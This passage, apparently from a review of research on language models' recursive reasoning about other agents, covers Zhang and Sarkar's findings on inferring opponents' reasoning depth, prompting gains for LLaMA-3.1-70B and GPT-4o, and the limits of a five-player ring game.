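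An agent interacting with others must also work out how deeply they reason, whereas the wording of a nested question specifies the depth. Zhang and Sarkar's models were much worse at inferring an opponent's level of reasoning than at acting on a stated level, but reasoning explicitly about the opponent's strategy substantially improved their overall results.

Prompting for an extra level seems to help weaker models more in open-ended conversation. Zhang and colleagues tried their first-order method in 100 simulated social scenes, with GPT-4 as the judge. LLaMA-3.1-70B's overall score rose from 2.98 to 3.52, while GPT-4o's rose from 3.51 to 3.59, which was not significant. GPT-4o may already have been doing some of this reasoning unprompted, or the judge may have favoured answers from a related model, as the researchers suspect.

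Larger groups make it harder to tell what a depth score means. Zhang and Sarkar's 2026 ring game has five players. Each earns a bonus for choosing exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, or a smaller bonus for choosing exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. A level-*k* player expects both neighbours to choose the same number, so it can follow a single chain of predictions at any depth. In a real team, members may know different things and reason to different depths, so an agent would need a separate prediction for each of them. A model could do well in the ring game without being able to make these separate predictions.
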